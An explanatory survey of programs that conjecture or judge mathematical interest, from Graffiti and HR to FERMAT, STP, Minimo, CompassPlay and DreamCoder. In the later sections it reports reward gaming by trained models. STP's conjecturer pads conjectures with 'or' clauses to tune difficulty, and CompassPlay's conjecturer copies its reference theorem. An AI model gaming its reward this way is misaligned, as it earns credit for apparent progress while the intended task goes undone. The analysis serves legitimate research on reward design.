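Fajtlowicz also contributed a good deal of taste himself. He chose invariants that graph theorists already cared about. He threw out conjectures he could easily prove, recorded the rest in a document called "Written on the Wall", and sent promising ones to colleagues. He gave Graffiti two further filters. One removes inequalities whose sides are too close in meaning, and the other removes conjectures about a special type of graph when they also hold for a wider type.

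### What mathematicians did with the output

Colton and colleagues count over 60 papers that investigate Graffiti's conjectures. In 1988, Fan Chung proved Graffiti's conjecture that the average distance between two vertices of a connected graph is at most the graph's independence number. The following year, Noga Alon and Paul Seymour published a counterexample to the rank-colouring conjecture, which had also interested Fajtlowicz. *Conjecturing-Based Discovery of Patterns in Data* (2020) calls Graffiti the first program to produce research conjectures that led to new mathematical theory.

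Graffiti succeeded partly because it conjectures bounds on invariants. Many invariants are slow to compute, so a bound in terms of quicker ones is useful even if nobody finds it beautiful. AM lacked this advantage because a new definition in arithmetic doesn't save anyone work.

TxGraffiti, which Davila has developed since 2016, keeps the general approach but no longer builds formulas piece by piece. It starts from a fixed table of a few hundred graphs. Given a target invariant α, another invariant x and a condition on the graphs, it finds the numbers m and b that minimize the total gap between α and mx + b, while keeping α ≤ mx + b true for every stored graph that meets the condition.

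Four of the nine graphs in Davila's demonstration table are *regular*, meaning that within each graph, every vertex has the same number of edges. Their values of μ and α are (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4). The best line is α ≤ μ, which is exact on three of the graphs and off by 1 on the fourth. TxGraffiti made the same conjecture from its research data, and Davila reports that mathematicians have since proved it for all regular graphs with at least one edge. The theorem is useful because μ is quick to compute and α in general is not.

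TxGraffiti ranks its conjectures by how many stored graphs they are exact on. It then works down the list, usually keeping a conjecture only if it is exact on a graph where no earlier one is. Several of the conjectures it kept have become published theorems, but others turned out to be shallow. One of the shallow ones relates two standard invariants in graphs with at most three edges at each vertex, and Davila shows that it follows in a few lines from two elementary estimates. Easy facts can pass the filter because they can still add something to the current list.

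The newer software can also combine several invariants in one bound, which can then fit the stored graphs more tightly. Davila found that many of these bounds were less useful to experts because they were harder to interpret and less likely to suggest a proof, so the website uses one invariant at a time by default. Tightness is therefore a decent proxy for interest while the formulas are short, but a poor one if the program can tighten a bound just by adding terms.

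### HR's measures of a concept

Graffiti can add invariants together, but its user has to supply all other concepts. HR, which Colton, Bundy and Walsh developed in the late 1990s and named after Hardy and Ramanujan, makes its own. It stores each concept as a table of examples. The table for "divisor" has a row for every pair of a number and one of its divisors. HR has ten production rules that turn old tables into new ones, and FERMAT's rules are modelled on them. For example, counting the rows for each number gives its number of divisors, which HR can then use to define the primes as FERMAT does.

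HR can often turn a single concept into about 20 new ones, and it can combine any two into another, so it has to choose which to build on. It always develops the concept with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum of several measures, and the user sets the weights. Unlike AM's worths, these measures are formulas that HR can apply to any concept in any field.

Tsoukalas and colleagues re-implemented five of HR's measures for FERMAT. The table below gives the value of each measure for "prime", assuming that the program works with the numbers from 1 to 30 and has a theory of 20 items. The formulas for novelty and parsimony follow the verbal descriptions in Colton and colleagues' survey, with the constant of proportionality set to 1.

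| Measure | Formula | "Prime" | A dull concept that does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1 ÷ number of concepts that sort the numbers in the same way | 1/2, if there is one other definition of the primes | "Its number of divisors is one of its digits": 1 |
| Parsimony | 1 ÷ number of rows in the concept's table | 1/10 | "Equals 17": 1 |
| Applicability | examples ÷ all known cases | 10/30 | "Equals itself": 1 |
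| Comprehensibility | 1 ÷ number of construction steps | 1/3, starting from multiplication | "x times y is not z": 1 |
| Productivity | items built from the concept ÷ all items | 4/20, if four items use it | "Equals", if 12 items use it: 12/20 |

HR invented the dull concept in the first row. *A036433*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, credits the program with it. The number 14 qualifies because it has four divisors and contains the digit 4. But in base nine, 14 is written 15 and no longer qualifies. The concept is novel because it combines two unrelated things, a number's divisor count and its digits, and a program can make any number of concepts like that.

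The novelty formula printed in the FERMAT paper gives a higher score when there are more duplicates, whereas HR's gives a lower one. Colton and colleagues say that novelty in HR is inversely proportional to how often the program has already seen the same way of sorting. Tsoukalas and colleagues print it as the share of items in the theory that have the same examples and non-examples. Suppose a theory of 20 items has two definitions of the primes and the program adds a third. HR's score for "prime" falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but the score from the printed formula rises from 2/20 to 3/21.

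Tsoukalas and colleagues also define parsimony differently, as 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs. Every yes-or-no property of a single number therefore gets the maximum score of 1. The primes score the same as the numbers with exactly 17 divisors, and Tsoukalas and colleagues think this is probably why the measure was little use as a guide.

Adding several measures together can also go wrong, because their faults may not average out. If a property holds for k of the 30 numbers, HR's parsimony is 1/k and its applicability is k/30. The sum is highest when the property holds for only one number or for all 30, so a user who gave the two measures equal weight would make HR favour trivial properties. "Equals 17" and "equals itself" both get 1.03, while the primes get 0.43. The squares, with five examples, get 0.37, which is the lowest total possible for a property with at least one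 example.

HR also uses its conjectures to score concepts. When a new table matches an old one, HR conjectures that the two concepts are equivalent. It passes the conjecture to the theorem prover Otter and, if that fails, uses another program, MACE, to look for a counterexample. In *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh explain that HR's assessment of the theorems and proofs then feeds into the scores of the concepts involved. This gets closer to what makes primes valuable, because it gives a concept credit for what HR can prove about it. One of these assessments is surprise, the share of earlier concepts that went into making one of the two equivalent concepts but not both. But surprise can be high simply because one of the two definitions is needlessly roundabout.

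Users could avoid the problem of judging interest by giving HR a target. In one case the target was to tell apart the eight groups with up to six elements. (A group is a set with a multiplication that obeys three rules.) HR found a function that counts the triples of elements with a ∗ b = c and b ∗ c = a, which has a different value for each group (1, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 18). This is a neat answer that few people would have thought of, but the user had supplied the goal, so HR only had to measure how close each concept came to it.

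### The refactorable numbers

HR's best-known invention, the *refactorable* number, came from exploring without a target. A number is refactorable if its number of divisors divides it. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. MathWorld's *Refactorable Number* lists the first few as 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36.

HR defined these numbers the first time Colton tried it on number theory. He noticed the sequence because it mixed odd and even numbers, had plenty of terms below 100, and showed no obvious pattern. He didn't find it in the encyclopedia of sequences, and only then read HR's definition, which was simpler than he had expected. In February 1999 he published a paper about the numbers, calling them a machine invention. In March, Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper told him that they had defined the same numbers in 1990, under the name "tau numbers". Lenat had similarly learned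 that Ramanujan had anticipated a concept AM produced.

HR also made conjectures about the refactorable numbers. One implied that a square refactorable number is never divisible by one less than its number of divisors. This was plausible given HR's data, which only covered the numbers up to 100. The first counterexample is 36,360,900, which has 135 divisors and is divisible by both 135 and 134. Colton himself conjectured that no three consecutive numbers are all refactorable, and MathWorld credits Zelinsky with a proof in 2002.

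Two mathematicians had independently found the concept worth a paper, which is some evidence that HR can produce interesting concepts. It is weaker evidence that HR can recognise them, since Colton picked this one out by eye, and most of the other new sequences didn't seem of great interest to him. A paper is also a fairly low bar, since mathematicians enjoy playing with many kinds of number. Refactorable numbers don't seem to have helped anyone prove much about anything else, and Hardy would probably have said that they lack generality.

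HR's simpler measures barely distinguish refactorable numbers from primes. There are seven refactorable numbers up to 30 and ten primes, so their parsimony is 1/7 against 1/10 and their applicability is 7/30 against 10/30. Starting from multiplication, the refactorable numbers take four steps to construct and the primes take three. None of these figures reflects unique factorisation, which gives the primes much of their importance. Colton and colleagues recognise that a program often has to judge a concept as soon as it appears, though its true interest may emerge only much later.

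By the time of their survey, HR had found 14 interesting sequences missing from the encyclopedia. Only one of them, the refactorable numbers, was known to have been defined before. HR had also found the theorem that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, so is the count of its divisors. For example, 16 has five divisors, and they add up to 31.

Colton and colleagues also describe how the use of a measure tends to change as a program develops. At first it prunes the output for a human reader. Later it directs the search, and eventually it may determine which concepts the program can reach. HR's measure of comprehensibility went through all three stages. A bad score does more harm at the later stages. If it only prunes, the reader misses some good concepts and sees some dull ones. If it directs the search, the program also builds on the dull concepts, and much of the theory may derive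 from them.

### Letting a search write the score

Colton, Bundy and Walsh chose HR's scoring formulas and let the user set the weights. Tsoukalas and colleagues used search to generate the whole scoring program, inside the FERMAT environment. They describe theory formation as a sequence of actions that each change the current state, which is a network of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far. Links in the network show which of these the program used to make others.

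An action can add a definition using one of FERMAT's nine rules. It can also add a conjecture that one concept implies another, that two concepts are equivalent, that a concept has no examples, or that its only examples belong to a given finite set. Or it can pass a conjecture to Z3, an automatic prover, which has two seconds to find a proof or a counterexample.

The list of items that earn a reward in number theory has 180 concepts, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook. They range from the most basic properties of equality to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list has 67 items about a finite field, a number system with 27 elements.

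FERMAT uses the scoring program twice at each step to choose an action. It first scores every definition in the theory and draws a few, favouring those with high scores. It then finds the actions that could use them, simulates a random selection of these actions, and scores each item that would result. Finally, it draws one of the simulated actions, again favouring high scores. It repeats this process for a 60-second *episode*, and the scoring program's grade is the average number of listed items per episode.

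Tsoukalas and colleagues searched for good scoring programs with a version of FunSearch, an existing method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code. The model receives some of the best programs so far and writes a new one. FERMAT tests and grades the new program, which then joins the pool from which later rounds draw examples. The model can use simple facts about an item, such as how many steps it took to make, how many examples it has, and how many other items depend on it.

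EvoAbstract, their own method, adds a step every eight rounds. A language model reads the high-scoring programs, picks out pieces of code that look reusable, and puts them in a library as named functions. The model that writes new scoring programs can then call these functions. So while FERMAT looks for mathematical abstractions, EvoAbstract builds up abstractions for judging them. (Other systems choose reusable code by how much it compresses a set of programs, but here the language model chooses.)

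Tsoukalas and colleagues ran each search four times from each of three starting theories, with 64 rounds per run. The "arithmetic" start has addition, multiplication and divisibility. The "bare" start has only zero, equality and the function that adds 1. The third start is the finite field. The figures are the average number of listed items per episode. For the two searches, they are based on the best program from each run, with the standard deviation across the four runs in brackets.

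| Scoring method | Arithmetic | Bare | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility, HR's best measure | 8.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| HR's measures with equal weights | 5.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Best of 64 programs by GPT-4o | 9.5 | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| FunSearch | 22.4 (2.7) | 10.2 (1.7) | 11.3 (4.1) |
| EvoAbstract | 24.0 (10.5) | 9.6 (3.0) | 9.8 (4.8) |

Weighting the measures equally did worse than using comprehensibility alone from all three starts. Novelty alone yielded 5.1 items from the arithmetic start, only slightly more than random actions. But if FERMAT's code follows the printed formula, its novelty measure rewards duplicates, so this result is little evidence about HR's novelty measure. The same doubt applies to the equal-weights result.

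For the comparison in the GPT-4o row, Tsoukalas and colleagues asked that 2024 language model for programs that would pick out what mathematicians find interesting, without showing it any results. The average program did only slightly better than random on the arithmetic start (6.5), and the best of the 64 reached 9.5. The searches more than doubled that, so feedback from earlier rounds made a real difference, not just trying many programs and keeping the luckiest. A current model might well write better programs at the first attempt.

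The evidence that the library of functions helped is much weaker. EvoAbstract leads by 1.6 items on the arithmetic start, but the standard deviation across its runs is 10.5. With four runs each, the uncertainty in the difference is about 5 items. EvoAbstract did slightly worse than FunSearch on the other two starts, also by margins well within the noise.

Tsoukalas and colleagues explain the weaker results as "lock-in" to early abstractions. On those two starts, EvoAbstract improved faster at first and then levelled off, while FunSearch kept improving. The explanation is plausible. The writing model's input in each round includes the library and encouragement to use it, and functions are never removed from the library. New programs therefore tend to resemble the early successes, which makes it harder to find a different approach. But the averages alone can't establish that EvoAbstract does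 worse than FunSearch on those starts. Running EvoAbstract with a library that sometimes discards old functions would test the lock-in explanation more directly.

### What the reward teaches

The evolved programs are short enough to read, an advantage over a neural network, but the names in them can be misleading. EvoAbstract's best program from the bare start uses a function called "calculate_uniqueness_score_v2". It takes a concept's examples, removes any that are also non-examples, and divides the number left by one more than the number of examples. Nothing can be both an example and a non-example, so the removal step has no effect. A concept with ten examples scores 10/11 and one with a hundred scores 100/101, so the function rewards concepts for having many examples rather than for being unique.

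The same program gives its largest weight to "influence", which rises with the number of items a concept descends from and the number that descend from it. Influence resembles productivity and has the same weakness. Equality is present from the start, so many items descend from it, which raises its score. FERMAT then uses it more, and it gains still more descendants. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their best scores overvalue "equals", and that this fills the theory with redundant or vacuous statements. They add that equality is important early on, so a score that favours it can still get a good grade over a 60-second episode.

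The grade also depends on things unrelated to interest. Because an episode has a time limit instead of a fixed number of steps, a score that steers FERMAT towards statements Z3 can settle quickly allows more steps, and so more chances to reach a listed item. The list also repeats some ideas. It includes "even" both as "divisible by 2" and as "double some number", so that either route earns a reward. This makes learning easier, but the 24 items may cover noticeably fewer than 24 distinct ideas.

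Every item on the list counts the same, whether it is a basic property of equality or the definition of a prime. A score can therefore do well by leading to many easy items without reaching the ideas that would lead to more of the subject. The searches recovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors from the bare start, and they also reached powers and primes from the arithmetic start. But by the time FERMAT found the primes, its theory was so large that useful actions involving them were hard to pick out. It also found few of the listed conjectures, which Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute to a conjecture having fewer correct statements than a definition.

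A larger problem is that they graded the scoring programs on the same list that had guided the search, and ran a separate search for each starting theory. The results show that a search can find a program that reaches a known set of textbook items about two and a half times as fast as HR's best measure. That is useful, and it supports the idea that simple features of a concept carry some information about its value, but it doesn't show whether the program has learned anything general. To test this, one could hide all the items about primes, evolve a score on the rest, and see whether it still leads FERMAT to primes. One could also try a score evolved on whole numbers on the finite field.

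Neither experiment would test judgements about new mathematics, because the hidden items would also be known mathematics. If HR's refactorable numbers had come up in FERMAT, they would have received no credit unless someone had already put them on the list.

Gangloff says that systems of this kind learn interestingness from their own exploration, independently of what humans select. This seems slightly too strong, because people chose the textbook and the items on the list, and their choices determine the reward. However, the list records very little human judgement. It identifies 180 items as worth having, but not which matter most or which similar items people considered and left out.

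## Rewarding what is just hard enough to learn or prove

The scores that Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved for FERMAT depended on a list of ideas that people already valued. Another approach needs no such list because it rewards a learner for its own improvement. On this view, something is interesting while the learner is getting better at predicting or proving it, and boring once the learner has mastered it or if the learner cannot make progress.

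### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has developed this idea since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a learner that stores everything it has observed and keeps trying to describe that history in fewer bits. In practice it uses a predictor. An event to which the predictor gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record, so good predictions make a short description. Whenever the predictor changes, the learner receives

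reward = L(history, old predictor) − L(history, new predictor)

where L is the length of the description in bits. A reinforcement learning program then picks the actions that it expects to bring the most reward. Schmidhuber's example from science is Newton's law of gravity, a short rule that greatly shortens the record of a great many falling apples. He reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large savings like this one.

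Suppose a learner watches one of three streams, 100 bits at a time, and updates its predictor after each batch. The first stream is all zeros, and the learner already gives each zero a probability of 0.99. Each update divides the probability it gives to a 1 by ten. The second stream is coin flips. The third alternates between 0 and 1, but the learner at first treats it as coin flips. Over three updates, its probability for the correct next bit in the third stream rises from 0.5 to 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999. The table gives the description length of 100 bits at each stage and the total reward under two schemes. "Surprise" rewards the learner by the length of each batch before the update, and "progress" rewards it by how much the update reduces that length.

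| Stream | At first | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 | Total surprise | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Coin flips | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Alternating | 100 | 15.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 117 | 100 |

A learner that seeks surprise will choose the coin flips, and its preference will grow stronger with time, because the alternating stream becomes predictable and the noise never does. Schmidhuber's first system, from 1990, had this flaw because it rewarded prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. His 1991 version instead rewarded improvements in the predictor. A second network learned to forecast how much the predictor would change, and it could learn that noise leaves the predictor roughly unchanged. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement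 learning* (2019) adds that rewarding the degree of compression would fail in the opposite way, since an agent could collect reward by sitting in the dark, where its view is perfectly predictable.

The formula has to compare the two predictors on the same data. If it compared the description of yesterday's data with that of today's, an agent could watch noise for a day, move to a dark room, and earn nearly 99 bits per batch without learning anything. The description also has to include the predictor itself. Otherwise a predictor that memorised 100 coin flips would seem to have saved 100 bits, when those bits had only moved into the predictor.

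Progress also depends on the learner. A short program can generate the digits of π, but Schmidhuber points out that a learner which only gathers statistics on recent digits will predict the next one no better than by guessing. This dependence may be an advantage for a theory of curiosity, but it is a problem for a theory of mathematical value, since few mathematicians would say that π becomes interesting only when someone finds the program.

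Schmidhuber applies the principle to art, jokes and pure mathematics, mostly through examples, and proposes experiments to test whether people enjoy things most when their predictions are improving fastest. Work on the idea continues, for instance in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026). Even if the principle keeps a learner from being attracted to noise, it still rewards learning many pointless things. For example, a learner would make real progress on each of a thousand card games with arbitrary rules.

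### Minimo: starting from the axioms

Measuring progress on a conjecture directly would require training a prover on it and then testing the prover again. Estimating how hard the conjecture currently is for the prover takes much less computation. A conjecture the prover never proves is like the coin flips, because it yields no correct proof to learn from, and one it always proves is like the zeros. Systems of this kind therefore reward conjectures in between, usually close to the limit of what the prover can do.

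Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues published in 2024, starts with only a language model with random weights and the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The model writes conjectures symbol by symbol, and the program blocks any symbol that would make the statement ill-formed, so even the untrained model writes meaningful statements. The same model then guides the search for a proof by suggesting steps and estimating which partial proofs are promising.

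When the search succeeds, Minimo estimates difficulty from the probability the model assigned to the proof. If the model gave the three steps of a proof probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the whole proof had a probability of 1/64, or a description length of 6 bits in Schmidhuber's sense. Minimo labels the conjectures with the least likely proofs as hard, and trains the model to generate more like them. What counts as hard changes as the model improves, because proofs that used to be unlikely become likely. Failed searches also supply training data, because they have usually proved other statements along the way, and Minimo relabels these as if they had been the goal.

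In all three subjects, the conjectures became harder and the model got better at finding proofs. But the experiments were small. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, note that Minimo ran for five rounds in a simplified setting with a finite choice of proof steps. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, point out that Minimo's conjectures tended to get longer and more complicated rather than deeper.

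### STP: conjectures that the prover can barely prove

Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) applies the idea to Lean and to Isabelle, another proof assistant. Dong and Ma start with a language model already trained on a lot of mathematics and train it for two roles. To teach it to conjecture, they collect pairs of theorems from the same library file whose proofs use the same lemma. They give the model the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, and train it to write the second theorem.

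Each round then goes as follows.

1. The conjecturer receives a statement that the prover has already proved, the proof, and a lemma from that proof. It writes a new conjecture.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture, and 32 at each statement in a fixed training set that it has not yet proved. The proof assistant checks them all.
3. STP keeps a conjecture if between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeed, and if a successful proof uses the lemma. The second condition keeps the conjecture related to its starting point.
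4. It divides the length of the shortest proof found by the length of the conjecture, and drops the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratios. These are long statements with short proofs, which usually means padding.
5. It weights the remaining conjectures so that their mix of topics resembles that of the unproved statements. Without this step, the conjecturer could earn its reward by writing about one topic forever.
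6. The conjecturer trains on the weighted conjectures. The prover trains on its correct proofs of anything that it proves less than half the time.

Dong and Ma ran STP for 48 rounds in Lean, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematical language. The best earlier result, 13.2%, came from a different model, but STP also proved more than the standard method, which trains only on proofs of the given statements, when both started from the same model. Many LeanWorkbook statements are unprovable because they were translated badly. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the statements that STP had failed to prove and judged only seven provable, so STP may have proved about half of the provable statements.

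An experiment in Isabelle shows that the gain came from the conjectures. At one stage, 131 of the prover's 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded, so those statements gave it almost nothing to learn from, while it was proving at least 47% of the conjectures. STP's scores are now out of date. It proved 65.0% of miniF2F, a test set of school-level competition problems, with 3,200 attempts at each problem. AlphaNeural, a site that hosts AI models, lists a newer prover at 93.3% with 32 attempts at each.

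Two of the three conjectures that Dong and Ma print as examples have visible flaws. In one, the conjecturer turned the fact that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 into the claim that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1, even though the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma call the statement unusual, but think it may help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory. The other sensibly generalises the sum of a particular series by replacing a specific number with a variable a, but adds the condition that a lies between 0 and 1, which is unnecessary because the formula holds for every a.

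### How "or" defeats a difficulty reward

The flaws get much worse if training continues for longer. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP drifts towards a few topics despite the weighting. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which both STP authors co-wrote, reports a more serious failure. The team gave a prover 3,323 target problems and trained a conjecturer to write easier, related ones. When difficulty was the only reward, statements of the form "A or B or C or ..." eventually made up more than 80% of the conjecturer's output, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

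A conjecturer can earn more reward by joining statements with "or". Suppose a conjecture joins eight inequalities this way, and only one of them is true and it is trivial to prove. A prover that picks an inequality at random and tries to prove it will succeed about one time in eight, which is in the range that these systems reward most. The conjecture is difficult only because the prover has to find the trivial inequality, and proving it involves no new mathematics. Adding another false inequality lowers the success rate further and can never make the whole statement false, so the conjecturer can adjust the difficulty almost at will.

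Bailey and colleagues' remedy, which they call the Guide, is a language model that reads each conjecture next to its target. It gives up to 5 points for relevance, then scores the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4 and redundant conditions as 0 or 1. If complexity is 3 or more, the Guide's score is zero. Otherwise it is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. The conjecturer's reward is this score times the prover's failure rate, except that conjectures the prover never proves, and the easiest 30%, earn nothing. A relevant lemma (4 points) with a fairly simple conclusion (1) and no redundant conditions scores 6. If the prover succeeds once in eight attempts, the reward is 6 × 7/8 = 5.25, before the program rescales the rewards in each batch. The eight joined inequalities would get zero for the same success rate.

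With the Guide, the conjectures stayed close to the targets in length and form throughout training. The system overtook STP after about a million attempted proofs. After 6.3 million, its 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The small model had an advantage, because it had been training on these problems and the large one got only four attempts at each.

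The Guide's rubric is a set of hand-written rules, as in AM. Bailey and colleagues wrote it by watching a long trial run, noting the faults in the conjectures, and telling the Guide to mark them down. The rubric therefore covers the faults they saw, and a conjecturer trained for longer might produce others. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems.

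### Estimating progress again

A prover can learn much more from one conjecture than from another that is equally hard. A method called SOAR measures this progress directly. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems, tests the copy on a reference set, and rewards the whole group for any gain. This takes a lot of computation. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the gain from gradients instead. A gradient gives the direction in which training on an example would push the model's parameters. If g is the gradient for a new problem and g_ref is the gradient for the reference problems, then a small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the error on the reference problems by about η⟨g, g_ref⟩. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so a problem can't score well just by having a large gradient.

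The error here is the standard one for language models, which equals the average description length of the solutions, up to a choice of units. So this reward is close to Schmidhuber's compression progress, except that it measures progress on problems the designers chose rather than on the learner's whole history.

In the Lean experiments, the reference was the proof of the theorem the conjecturer had just been shown. The conjecturer learned to return that theorem with little or no change. By round 75, 96% of its eligible conjectures were near copies, and many differed only in variable names. Copying gamed the reward because nothing aligns with a theorem's gradient better than the theorem itself. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much a conjecture's wording differed from the theorem's cut copying to under 0.5%.

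With that correction, CompassPlay needed 40% less computing time to solve as many targets as a difficulty reward had solved in 150 rounds. But after 150 rounds each, CompassPlay had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets and the difficulty reward 2,010, and each method was run only once. In separate experiments on programming problems, CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests. When both methods had the same computing time, 69 GPU-hours, those leads shrank to 1.0 and 0.7 points. As of late 2026, better rewards clearly prevent some absurd conjectures, but they seem to bring only modest gains over rewarding difficulty alone.

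### Good exercises and good theorems

A conjecture can be valuable as training material, as mathematics, or both, and Bailey and colleagues' experiments help to separate the two. Without the Guide, the conjecturer produced statements that no mathematician would want, but the prover still did much better than one trained on the targets alone. These conjectures were nearly as good for training as those produced with the Guide. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate what share of the targets each version would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so the Guide's benefit is probably real but small.

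In another version, the conjecturer had no target and was rewarded only for difficulty. It produced plenty of hard, provable conjectures, but they didn't help with the targets at all. So difficulty is an unreliable proxy even for training value. Relevance to the targets seems to have mattered more than elegance.

A theorem also loses its training value once a prover can reliably prove it. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes then earns nothing under any of these rewards, which is right because more practice on it would be a waste. It is still just as important in number theory, which fits Hardy's distinction between depth and difficulty. Theorems are also usually useful because later proofs can build on them, but proving a conjecture in STP changes the model's parameters without making the conjecture available as a lemma.

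Chen and Li model the problem mathematically as a network of theorems, in which two theorems are linked if every prover of a given kind would have similar success with both. If the network is well connected, a conjecturer that moves at random between linked theorems is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But the new theorems could all be ever longer pieces of arithmetic, so a large number of them is weak evidence of taste.

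One proposal is to count the theorems within a few links of something the prover can prove. A prover that can prove six theorems spread across two clusters reaches more of the network than one that can prove six in a single cluster. This measure should discourage a conjecturer from producing endless variations on one idea. However, it counts every theorem in the network equally, so it measures breadth rather than importance.

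### Asking a language model what is interesting

Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds also have trouble with tasks that are learnable but pointless. *OMNI* (2023) says the challenge is to find tasks that are "not only learnable but also interesting", and notes that nobody has defined interestingness well enough to measure it. It instead asks a language model which tasks are interesting, on the grounds that such models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from their training text.

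*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this to tasks that a model invents, along with the code for each task's environment. The system gives the model a few related tasks from an archive, and the model proposes a new one. The system then finds the most similar tasks in the whole archive, and a model judges whether the new one is interesting compared with them, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. This check helps because the archive is too large for the model to read while inventing a task, and because judging a task is often easier than creating one. Researchers similarly search the literature to see whether an idea is new.

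The judgement in these systems comes from human writing. This is an advantage over difficulty and progress, which don't measure what people care about. For the same reason, the judge will probably favour the kinds of thing that people have already written about with enthusiasm. Gangloff has measured how well such judges agree with mathematicians' own selections of theorems.

It also matters whether a system only asks for interesting problems or also checks that they are interesting. When Bailey and colleagues removed the targets, their instructions still asked the conjecturer for a theorem that was "interesting and mathematically meaningful", but the reward depended only on difficulty, and the resulting conjectures did not help. In OMNI-EPIC, a model judges whether each task is interesting. A task generator trained to pass that check would be rewarded for interesting tasks, but also for tasks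 that the model wrongly judged to be interesting.

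## Finding reusable code by compressing programs

Unlike STP's training, *library learning* produces named ideas to build on. A program solves a set of problems, looks for code that recurs in its solutions, and turns that code into named functions for later problems. AM lacked this kind of new vocabulary when its definitions grew too long.

Most of these systems choose functions by compression, favoring those that minimize the combined length of the programs and the functions themselves.

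### What a function has to save

Storing a function takes some tokens once, and each use of it saves some. Suppose the expression 2 × (1 + square(x)) appears in three programs, with a different x each time. Ignoring brackets, its fixed part has five tokens (2, ×, 1, + and "square"). If a library defines f(x) as this expression, each occurrence shrinks to f and its argument, which saves four tokens. The definition takes six tokens, five for the fixed part and one to mark where the argument goes. Three uses therefore save 3 × 4 − 6 = 6 tokens overall and two uses save 2, but a single use adds 2.

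For a pattern with k fixed tokens and a arguments, used N times, the formula is

saving = N(k − 1) − (k + a)

This assumes that every token counts equally, that the function's name is one token, and that brackets and function calls don't count. It also assumes that each argument appears once in the pattern and that no two uses overlap. The arguments cancel out because they appear in the program with or without the function. If an argument appears twice in the pattern, the function saves more tokens, because each call includes that argument only once.

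The formula gives higher scores to patterns that are long and frequent, but longer patterns usually fit in fewer places. The score is a little like Hardy's generality because an idea scores well by appearing in many constructions, though it is based only on constructions already in the collection.

### DreamCoder's loop

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learns a library and a way of searching with it. Most of its tasks consist of a few examples of what a program should do, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.". The system repeats three steps.

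1. It tries to solve the tasks. A neural network looks at each task and estimates which functions its solution will need, and DreamCoder tries the most probable programs first.
2. It extends the library. It rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms to expose shared parts, and adds the functions that compress the solutions best.
3. It trains the network, half on tasks it has already solved and half on "dreams", which are new tasks it makes by running random programs written with the library.

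In the second step, DreamCoder looks for the library L that maximises

P(L) × ∏ₓ max P(x | ρ) P(ρ | L)

Here x ranges over the tasks, and the maximum is over rewritten versions ρ of the solution to x. P(L) is higher for shorter libraries, and P(ρ | L) is higher for programs that are short when written with L. For a task that consists of examples, P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program reproduces them and 0 if it doesn't. The negative logarithm of the product is the length of the library plus the lengths of the shortest solutions. This is the same trade-off as in the token formula, but with lengths measured in bits, as in Schmidhuber's work.

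On tasks about lists of numbers, DreamCoder first learned "filter", which keeps the elements that pass a test. It used filter to build a function that finds the largest element, then used that function to build one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the nth largest element for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This solution has five function calls. The same solution written in the original language has 32, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find that version.

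They explain the gain by noting that the work of finding a program grows roughly as breadth to the power of depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. Suppose the original language has 10 functions and a sorting program takes 32 calls. Then there are 10³² ways to choose the calls. After DreamCoder has learned 20 more functions, the program takes only five calls, and there are 30⁵ ways to choose them, or about 24 million. Useless functions make the search harder for the same reason. Ten more functions that sorting doesn't need would raise the number to about 100 million, unless the network had learned to ignore them.

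On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before any learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another test, it received numerical data from 60 physical laws and identities and learned 93% of them after building functions for vector operations and a general form of the inverse-square law. It also solved more unseen tasks than versions that lacked the library or the network. It solved more than versions that stored complete solutions without compressing them, too, which suggests that the choice of what to store mattered.

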